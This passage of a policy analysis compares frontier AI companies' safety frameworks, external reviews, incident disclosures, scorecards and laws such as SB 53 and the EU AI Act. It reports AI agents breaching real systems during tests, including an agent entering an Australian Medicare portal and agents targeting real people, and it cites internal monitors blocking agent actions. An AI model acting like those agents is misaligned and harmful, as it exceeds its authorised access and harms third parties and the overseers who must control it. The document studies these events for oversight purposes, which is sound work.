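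The evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was harder to check than the report METR was reviewing. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public version, along with the detailed list of the data the evaluators had seen. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on missing evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

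By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. A company has less to remove when reviewers have seen less, so an unredacted review is not necessarily more informative than a redacted one.

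External reviews also take time. The table measures the delay from the date of the evidence, not from the date of the company's report.

| Review by METR | Evidence up to | Review published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| August report, misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
| August report, automated research section | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

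METR estimates that the length of task leading models can complete now doubles about every 110 days. A review that takes 113 days may therefore describe models a full doubling behind the newest ones. Such a review can still lead a company to revise its report. After METR criticised two of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, in March and May 2026, the company prepared changes to both, and METR wrote a second review each time to take account of them. Anyone quoting those reports or reviews should therefore check which version they have.

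The corrections matter because the original evidence was sometimes thin. The staff survey behind the February report's conclusion on automated research, for example, covered only 16 people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also warns that the conclusion covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### How companies disclose incidents

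Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's sets a deadline for telling the public that a model has broken into a real system or escaped a test. Companies disclosed many such incidents in 2026, but the delays varied widely.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so the public typically waited several months. Those affected could also wait months. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. These descriptions can both be right, because a government needs to know about even a small breach so that it can check the damage itself and close the gap.

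Anthropic was slow to find its incidents, but it disclosed the first of them quickly. Members of the US Congress wrote in a follow-up letter to the company, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and made its first disclosure a week later. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents.

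The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. If so, that is a strong argument for publishing incidents promptly, because other companies may have the same fault without knowing it. Meta and Google also confirmed in August and September that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The members of Congress wrote that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information they had requested. They wanted a full timeline, the results of follow-up experiments and all of METR's findings. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment. The assessment is more useful than a bare announcement because it addresses why the models acted as they did.

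Sometimes someone other than the developer discloses an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests, according to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office. An outside tester that can publish its own findings gives the public a second source, but only for incidents in its own tests.

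The companies may define an incident differently, run different numbers of agents and search their records with different degrees of care, and they can disclose only the incidents they find. These totals therefore don't show that OpenAI's models are almost five times as dangerous as Anthropic's.

A fairer comparison would need figures like some of the others Anthropic has disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Staff received about 50 high-priority cases a week from a separate system that reviews transcripts afterwards.

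These figures give the scale of use as well as the number of alarms, but they don't show how many dangerous actions the monitors missed. Anthropic suggested that other developers publish similar measurements regularly. They would first need to agree on what counts as a decision and when a monitor should block one.

Reports on misuse by customers have a similar limitation. In September, Anthropic published its third such report since March 2025, covering seven kinds of harm. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* quotes the company as saying that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. These cases can warn other developers about new methods, but readers can't use them to calculate how common misuse is or how often the safeguards fail.

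### Breaches of the policy and whistleblowing

Companies have published little about breaches of their own safety policies. Anthropic's 2024 account of its late evaluations and missing elicitation is still one of the clearest disclosures. Its current policy requires it to promptly tell its board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but makes telling the public optional.

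From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for models that needed them. Anthropic arguably breached this requirement by running the models without the biological filters for thousands of poorly screened contractors, even though it didn't know this was happening. It disclosed the fault as a problem with its safeguards, which is the more important fact, but a regulator would also want to know whether the company had checked its own compliance with the policy.

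Employees are often the only people who could notice a breach of a safety policy early. Anthropic lets them report one anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

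Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such an agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Anthropic makes no matching promise about confidentiality agreements, so an employee who thinks a redaction is misleading may be able to say so but not reveal the redacted information.

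The 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted reports can object internally if the public version leaves out something important. For example, they could have compared the two statements about the factor of two.

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate, and to take corrective action if it substantiates the report. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. This is less than Anthropic offers, since a summary may omit evidence that an employee would want to challenge.

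Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The check could show whether a risk report came out on time or went to the board, but it does not cover whether the report's conclusions were right. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, compares companies' openness more broadly. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company satisfied. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it after release.

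| Result | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, the highest | 95 |
| Average in 2025 | 40 |
| xAI and Midjourney, the lowest | 14 |
| Average in 2024 | 58 |

The companies were least open about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

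The index is a poor substitute for reading safety disclosures. IBM came first by a wide margin but has no published framework for severe risks. A company could earn many points for describing its data and energy use without revealing whether its most capable internal model can evade monitoring. A board member concerned with catastrophic risk will learn more from a few individual indicators than from the total score.

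### How much secrecy is justified

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the best case for secrecy when he defended the cuts to METR's assessment. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that giving others "a roadmap" for going faster would worsen the risks METR had identified. This is a serious concern if METR is right about the acceleration. Disclosing details that would help someone steal a model or get around its filters is also a serious concern.

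But that argument does not cover everything a company might prefer to keep private. The statement that Anthropic's acceleration might exceed a factor of two would show an outside judge that the company was unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold, but it would help a competitor very little in training a better model. The date when staff began using a model, the number of serious incidents and the time it took to find them would also inform outside judges without helping competitors much. Companies should publish such facts by default and keep only their methods secret.

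Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason to withhold information. Some information is valuable to competitors without being dangerous to anyone, and a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in how the public sees its risks. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic accepted a useful limit by withholding commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. It also asked both METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviewers to make a similar judgement, but only during a full external review.

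When evidence is too dangerous to publish, someone independent still has to see it. METR did, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic's public report is good evidence that the arrangement can work. But the terms let Anthropic remove whatever it wanted from the published version. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. This would let people Anthropic did not choose see the evidence, without publishing the methods the company wants to keep from its rivals.

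## Scoring the policies side by side

Few people will read twelve safety policies in full, so outside groups have scored them. A board member may see only a "34%" or a "C+", which depends on what the graders read, which questions they asked and how much weight they gave each answer.

### A study of twelve policies

The most detailed attempt to score the policies is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. It rates all twelve published policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have decades of practice, so AI companies were bound to score badly, but the researchers chose the high standard to show the gaps.

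The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, including whether the company looks for dangers nobody has listed yet;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and what would show that it is near the limit;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks that they work;
- risk governance, or who decides, who can object and who audits.

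A policy scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scores 10%, and a moderately detailed answer with important gaps scores 50%. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. This should have kept the scoring consistent across companies, but it doesn't show how often independent raters would have agreed. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so anyone can check and dispute them.

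This is worth doing because the paper contains some careless errors. For example, it cites an article on contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents to support a point about companies' reputations. Such mistakes don't affect the scores, which are based on the text of the policies.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
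| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
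| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

G42's third place needs a caveat, which the researchers disclose: SaferAI helped to write G42's policy.

The most useful result is in the last row, which combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the clauses behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. That figure may be a little optimistic, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and a company that is unlikely to build the most dangerous models can promise more freely.

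Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying one another. G42 has a management risk committee, OpenAI has a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy, but most of the others have none of these. Risk analysis is harder to improve this way, because a policy combining the best existing clauses would still score only 39%. No company states its acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies also scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

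### How Amazon's wording became 25%

One criterion asks whether a company would put development on hold if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. Its checklist has three items:

1. a commitment to pause "development and/or deployment" until controls are sufficient;
2. a process for pausing development before the risk becomes unacceptable;
3. a process for withdrawing a model that is already in use.

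Amazon's policy says that if its safeguards cannot adequately reduce a model's risk, it will not deploy the model "until we have identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards". SaferAI's researchers noted that Amazon makes this commitment several times, but gave it only 25%, the score for a criterion "partially addressed with limited information". They marked Amazon down because it does not commit to halting development and because its promise may not cover internal use, since one passage says only that a model will not be "publicly deployed" without safeguards. None of the passages they quote deals with withdrawing a model.

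That seems fair, though a more generous rater could have defended 50%, since "and/or" in the first item allows a halt to deployment alone.

Some other companies' scores on this criterion are harder to accept. xAI received 50%, the highest score, although its policy said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, and METR does not count it as having a condition for halting development. Microsoft committed to halting both development and deployment but got 25%, the same as Amazon. The researchers considered Microsoft's trigger too vague, which is reasonable, but xAI's wording was hardly more precise.

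The criterion makes up 20% of a subgroup, which makes up 65% of the risk analysis group, which makes up 25% of the total:

- 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or 3.25% of the total.

Amazon's disputed 25% therefore contributes about 0.8 of a percentage point to its overall score. At 50% it would contribute 1.6 points, raising the overall score from about 17.8% to 18.6%, still behind Google DeepMind.

It also means that a company could abandon its promise to halt and lose very few marks. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included a unilateral pause. A score of zero would have lowered its total by about 1.6 points, from 34.25% to 32.6%, putting it just behind OpenAI, on 33.25%, but still far ahead of everyone else. Fully rescoring Anthropic's current policy would change other scores too, and some might rise. For anyone who thinks the halt is the most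 important part of a safety policy, the halt clauses themselves are a better basis for comparison than the total.

### How the weights change the order

SaferAI gave its four groups equal weight, which is a natural choice but not the only sensible one. A regulator might care more about whether a company has good safeguards than about how well it describes the danger. Suppose that risk treatment counted for 40% and each of the other groups for 20%:

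| Weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 = 21.3% | (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) ÷ 4 = 20.5% |
| Treatment 40%, others 20% each | 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0% | 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.8% |

Google DeepMind would overtake Meta even though neither company had changed its policy. A smaller adjustment would also put it ahead, as long as risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the score. OpenAI would likewise overtake Anthropic for first place if governance counted for less than about 19% and the other groups shared the rest equally.

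OpenAI's lead over most companies, however, does not depend on how the groups are weighted, because it scored higher than nine of the other eleven in all four groups. The other two, Anthropic and G42, scored higher than OpenAI on governance. The scores therefore support the claim that OpenAI's policy did better by these criteria than Microsoft's or Meta's, but not the claim that Meta's did better than Google DeepMind's.

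### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades each company as a whole, not just its policies. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports, benchmark results and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

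Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Each domain's grade was the average of the experts' grades, and the overall grade was the average of the six domain grades.

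The experts' individual grades are confidential, so a C+ could mean that every expert gave a C+, or that one gave a B+ and another a D+. Readers also cannot trace a grade in the index to a sentence in a company's policy, as they can with Amazon's 25% in SaferAI's study.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks only | SaferAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
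| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | No policy to score |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No policy to score |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No policy to score |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No policy to score |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. An A is worth 4.0 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. It had a C+ in the previous edition, so a headline about its lower grade could reflect a very small change in score.

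Companies can receive a grade in the safety frameworks column without having published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- this way, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI has a policy but received only a D, partly because no procedure connected its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

An average score can also hide a weakened commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised the reviewers' finding that four leading companies had weakened their commitments to pause. Yet Anthropic scored 2.66, almost the same as its 2.64 in the institute's July 2025 edition, before it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The reviewers noticed the change, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it, but it was only one of dozens of considerations behind the score. The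 indicators also changed between the two editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Some indicators reflect views about AI policy that not every regulator will share. Companies can gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute also considers companies' military work. Both may matter a great deal, but neither helps someone judge whether a threshold for biological weapons is set at the right level.

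Answering the questionnaire is one of the indicators, and it lets companies supply evidence that is not public. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but the graders also could not give the other four credit for practices they did not know about. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

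### Grading text, conduct or published evidence

SaferAI graded only what the policies said, while the index also includes test results, incidents and other evidence of what companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) took a third approach, scoring 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept commitments dating from 2023. The companies did best on provenance measures, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

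The 11 companies that scored zero for protecting their weights might have weak security, or strong security that they haven't disclosed. Anyone can check for a watermark, but a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences against theft.

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the Future of Life Institute did not try to assess it. SaferAI scored companies' descriptions of their security, so its scores don't measure whose models would be hardest to steal. Amazon, which gave nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards, came first with 74%. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40%, and xAI got zero because it said only that it had "appropriate" security standards.

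The difference between what a company writes and what it does is clearest with xAI. It scored 75% in SaferAI's study for committing to report its risks publicly, based on a policy from August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI's researchers cite this omission as an example of why a company's written commitment may not reflect its actions.

Graders can also reach opposite conclusions about the same arrangement. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises its leaders on risk. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override that group. Both positions are reasonable, since SaferAI's criterion was whether an advisory committee existed, while the institute was concerned with whether it could stop anything. SaferAI gave OpenAI only 50% on a separate criterion about challenging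 management, noting that its leaders could act without the group.

A study led by Marta Ziosi at Oxford compared companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards. Like SaferAI's study, it examines what companies have written, so it is better suited to finding gaps in a policy than to judging whether a company follows it.

### Where the rankings agree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the index's safety frameworks domain. Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last in both. The two rankings differ on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, the same two companies that swap places when the weights change. SaferAI's researchers attribute Meta's narrow lead to its more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They note that Google DeepMind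 scored 20% and Meta only 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' wider practices.

The two rankings are not independent, so their agreement confirms less than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI for its safety frameworks domain. Its experts did their own grading, but they could easily have missed an important clause if SaferAI had overlooked it. Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second in the institute's overall grades, which draw on much more evidence. That makes their lead over the other companies more credible, though a C+ is still a mediocre grade.

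### Which grades are out of date

SaferAI's study is mostly a record of how the policies stood in late 2025. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, the first version of Meta's, and the August 2025 version of xAI's. All four companies have since issued new versions, and so has Microsoft. Of the five leading companies, only OpenAI still has the policy SaferAI scored, and OpenAI is rewriting it.

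Google DeepMind and xAI revised their policies during the study, so the researchers could measure the effect. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 dropped that figure and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The researchers lowered both companies' scores, but in their summary of Google DeepMind they still praise it for the councils it no longer names, so the written comments can be older than the scores beside them.

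The July 2026 index is more current. Its evidence runs to 3 June, so it covers version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and the revisions that Google DeepMind and Meta made in April, but not xAI's June framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, or OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December, before any of the 2026 revisions.

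SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which the Future of Life Institute lists as last updated in July 2026. These are a better source of recent scores than the study, provided the reader checks which version of each policy they cover. For a policy version newer than those rated, a reviewer can apply the published criteria directly, starting with the few that matter most to the decision.

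## Governing an industry whose policies differ

Regulators would need more than a ranking of the policies, however accurate, to decide whether companies can safely keep writing their own. Some policies are much better than others, but the differences between them weaken the whole system of voluntary policies.

Results from different companies cannot be compared. If Microsoft and OpenAI each rate a model High for biological weapons, the two models may still differ greatly in danger because the companies measure uplift from different baselines.

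Each company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and the executives who make that judgment are responsible for its revenue too. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

A company can also withdraw its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and any government that had planned around it had no say in the decision.

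### Why the least careful developer matters most

The total risk can depend far more on the riskiest developer than on the average one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a sixth has a 2% chance, and the risks are independent. The sixth developer then accounts for most of the total risk.

| What changes | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
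|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.999⁵ × 0.98 | 2.5% |
| The five careful developers halve their risk | 1 − 0.9995⁵ × 0.98 | 2.2% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 1 − 0.999⁵ × 0.99 | 1.5% |
| The five careful developers shut down | 1 − 0.98 | 2.0% |
| The careless developer becomes as safe as the others | 1 − 0.999⁶ | 0.6% |

Bringing the careless developer up to the others' standard would remove about three quarters of the risk, while shutting down all five careful developers would remove only a fifth. A regulator with limited staff would therefore do better to enforce a modest minimum standard for every developer than to persuade the most careful one to improve further.

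The example leaves out differences in model capability. A developer with poor safeguards and a weak model may be less dangerous than one with good safeguards and a very capable model, so the company with the worst policy is not necessarily the most dangerous. The example also leaves out the connections between developers' risks. Developers copy one another's safety methods, and competition can push them all to hurry.

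### The argument against stopping alone

AI companies often defend their pace with a collective-action argument. Each developer gains from moving fast, while everyone shares the danger. A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence, and its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. So each carries on, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes this pressure on both companies and countries. Anthropic used a version of the argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

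The invented numbers support the argument for the careful developers but not for the careless one. If one of the five careful developers shut down, the total risk would fall only from 2.49% to 2.39%. Even that reduction would disappear if its customers and researchers moved to the careless developer and raised that developer's risk from 2% to 2.1%. If the careless developer shut down, the total would fall to 0.5%. The argument therefore does not excuse a company that creates most of the risk, though any company can convince itself that it is one of the careful five.

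For a careful company, then, a lot depends on how its rivals respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that good practice spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have mentioned a practice, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

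In September, Anthropic committed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

However, a developer gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by pausing for a long time, so rivals may be slower to copy a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei admits that a company accelerates the field by being ahead, and that it can also set an example from behind, though less powerfully.

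Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the problem is overstated because developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Companies don't want their models to cause a disaster, but Fladgate also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures, so those incentives have not been enough to prevent serious mistakes.

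The kind of collective-action problem developers face also matters. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer in two possible situations. Higher numbers are better.

| What the developer does | Situation A: rival slows | Situation A: rival races | Situation B: rival slows | Situation B: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Situation A is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties. In situation B, which game theorists call an assurance game, a developer would rather slow down if it were sure its rival would too. Reliable checks on what each company is doing might be enough to sustain an agreement.

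Several leaders say they are in something like situation B. Within nine hours on 12 September, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove it by slowing down without waiting for the government.

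Both companies have since delayed or paused some training on their own, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is false. It is still plausible that none can do so for long. The delays so far have lasted days or weeks, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

China complicates the argument because American companies could lose their lead to it even if they all slowed down together. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used that time for alignment. He also accepts that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. He rejects a full pause and supports export controls to protect that lead.

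In the AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

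Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long the safety work will take. American companies could do it within their lead if it takes months, but no domestic policy will provide enough time if it takes many years. Nobody knows which estimate is right. Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing whether China is willing to cooperate instead of assuming the answer, but the attempt would use up part of the lead, and a government that thought the lead was very short might not take that risk.

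### The case for variety

Having different policies has advantages while the science is new. If a government had turned Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, every developer would have had to meet a sixfold safety margin that Anthropic itself could not establish with confidence. A uniform rule might also have prevented companies from trying ideas that have worked better, such as Meta's use of simple hacking puzzles to decide which models need closer study.

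Developers can learn from one another's experiments only if they can compare the results, so variety is more useful in safeguards than in measurement. A developer could, for example, keep its own method of filtering dangerous requests and still report its results against the same baseline as everyone else.

Policies should also fit the developer's products. Magic builds coding models, so it has good reason to concentrate on hacking and automated research. Cohere gives more attention to ordinary harms such as malware. Requiring every small developer to prepare for the automation of all AI research would make little sense. Lehane likewise wants federal safety requirements to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems.

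Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, worries instead that common rules will entrench the leading companies. He accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but he has a point about cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do and to subsidise the audit where necessary.

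Cohere is also willing to accept common rules when it helps write them. In November 2026, it signed an international declaration whose signatories promise to develop common technical standards.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union already have laws that apply to frontier safety policies. The table gives their main terms and describes the two American laws as enacted.

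| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Safety policy | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer must publish it and follow it | Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
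| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to review their public safety policies every year, explain material changes within 30 days, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects whistleblowers and bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban limits what a company can say in a voluntary policy, even if it keeps a separate document for legal purposes.

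The European code specifies more of what a company's policy must contain. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable risk tiers, decide whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed, and give the AI Office a report on each model. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

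None of these laws sets the capability thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, but the company decides which capabilities would make one likely. Companies also define their own tiers under the European code. Suppose one developer strengthens its safeguards when a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another waits until a model can replace a leading specialist. Both could satisfy SB 53 if they publish and follow their policies. The AI Office has more scope to object that the second developer has accepted too much risk.

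The penalties also differ. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to stop such a company from releasing a valuable model, although the resulting publicity and lawsuits might.

The reporting rules also have gaps. California's definition of a critical incident depends mostly on death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone might fall outside that definition, and several of the 2026 incidents were roughly like this. Lehane argues that developers should also have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models enter without permission.

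### Whether the laws have narrowed the differences

The laws have probably made the dangers that developers' policies cover more uniform. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, for example, all cover manipulation in documents they wrote or updated in response to them. The laws have also made the timing of disclosure more uniform, because California no longer lets a large developer publish its report weeks after releasing the model, as Google and xAI did in 2025.

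SB 53 gives a cautious company reason to promise less about halting development. The law requires companies to follow their own policies, so any definite promise becomes a legal duty, while saying the company "may" do something creates hardly any obligation. OpenAI's legal document is consistent with this, since it omits the development halt in the company's voluntary framework. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents.

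The laws don't explain all the loosening. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in parts of its policy in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. The evidence suggests that the laws have narrowed the differences in what companies disclose and which dangers their policies cover, but companies can still choose very different thresholds and halt commitments. The laws also give companies a reason to keep their strongest promises out of any document a court might enforce.

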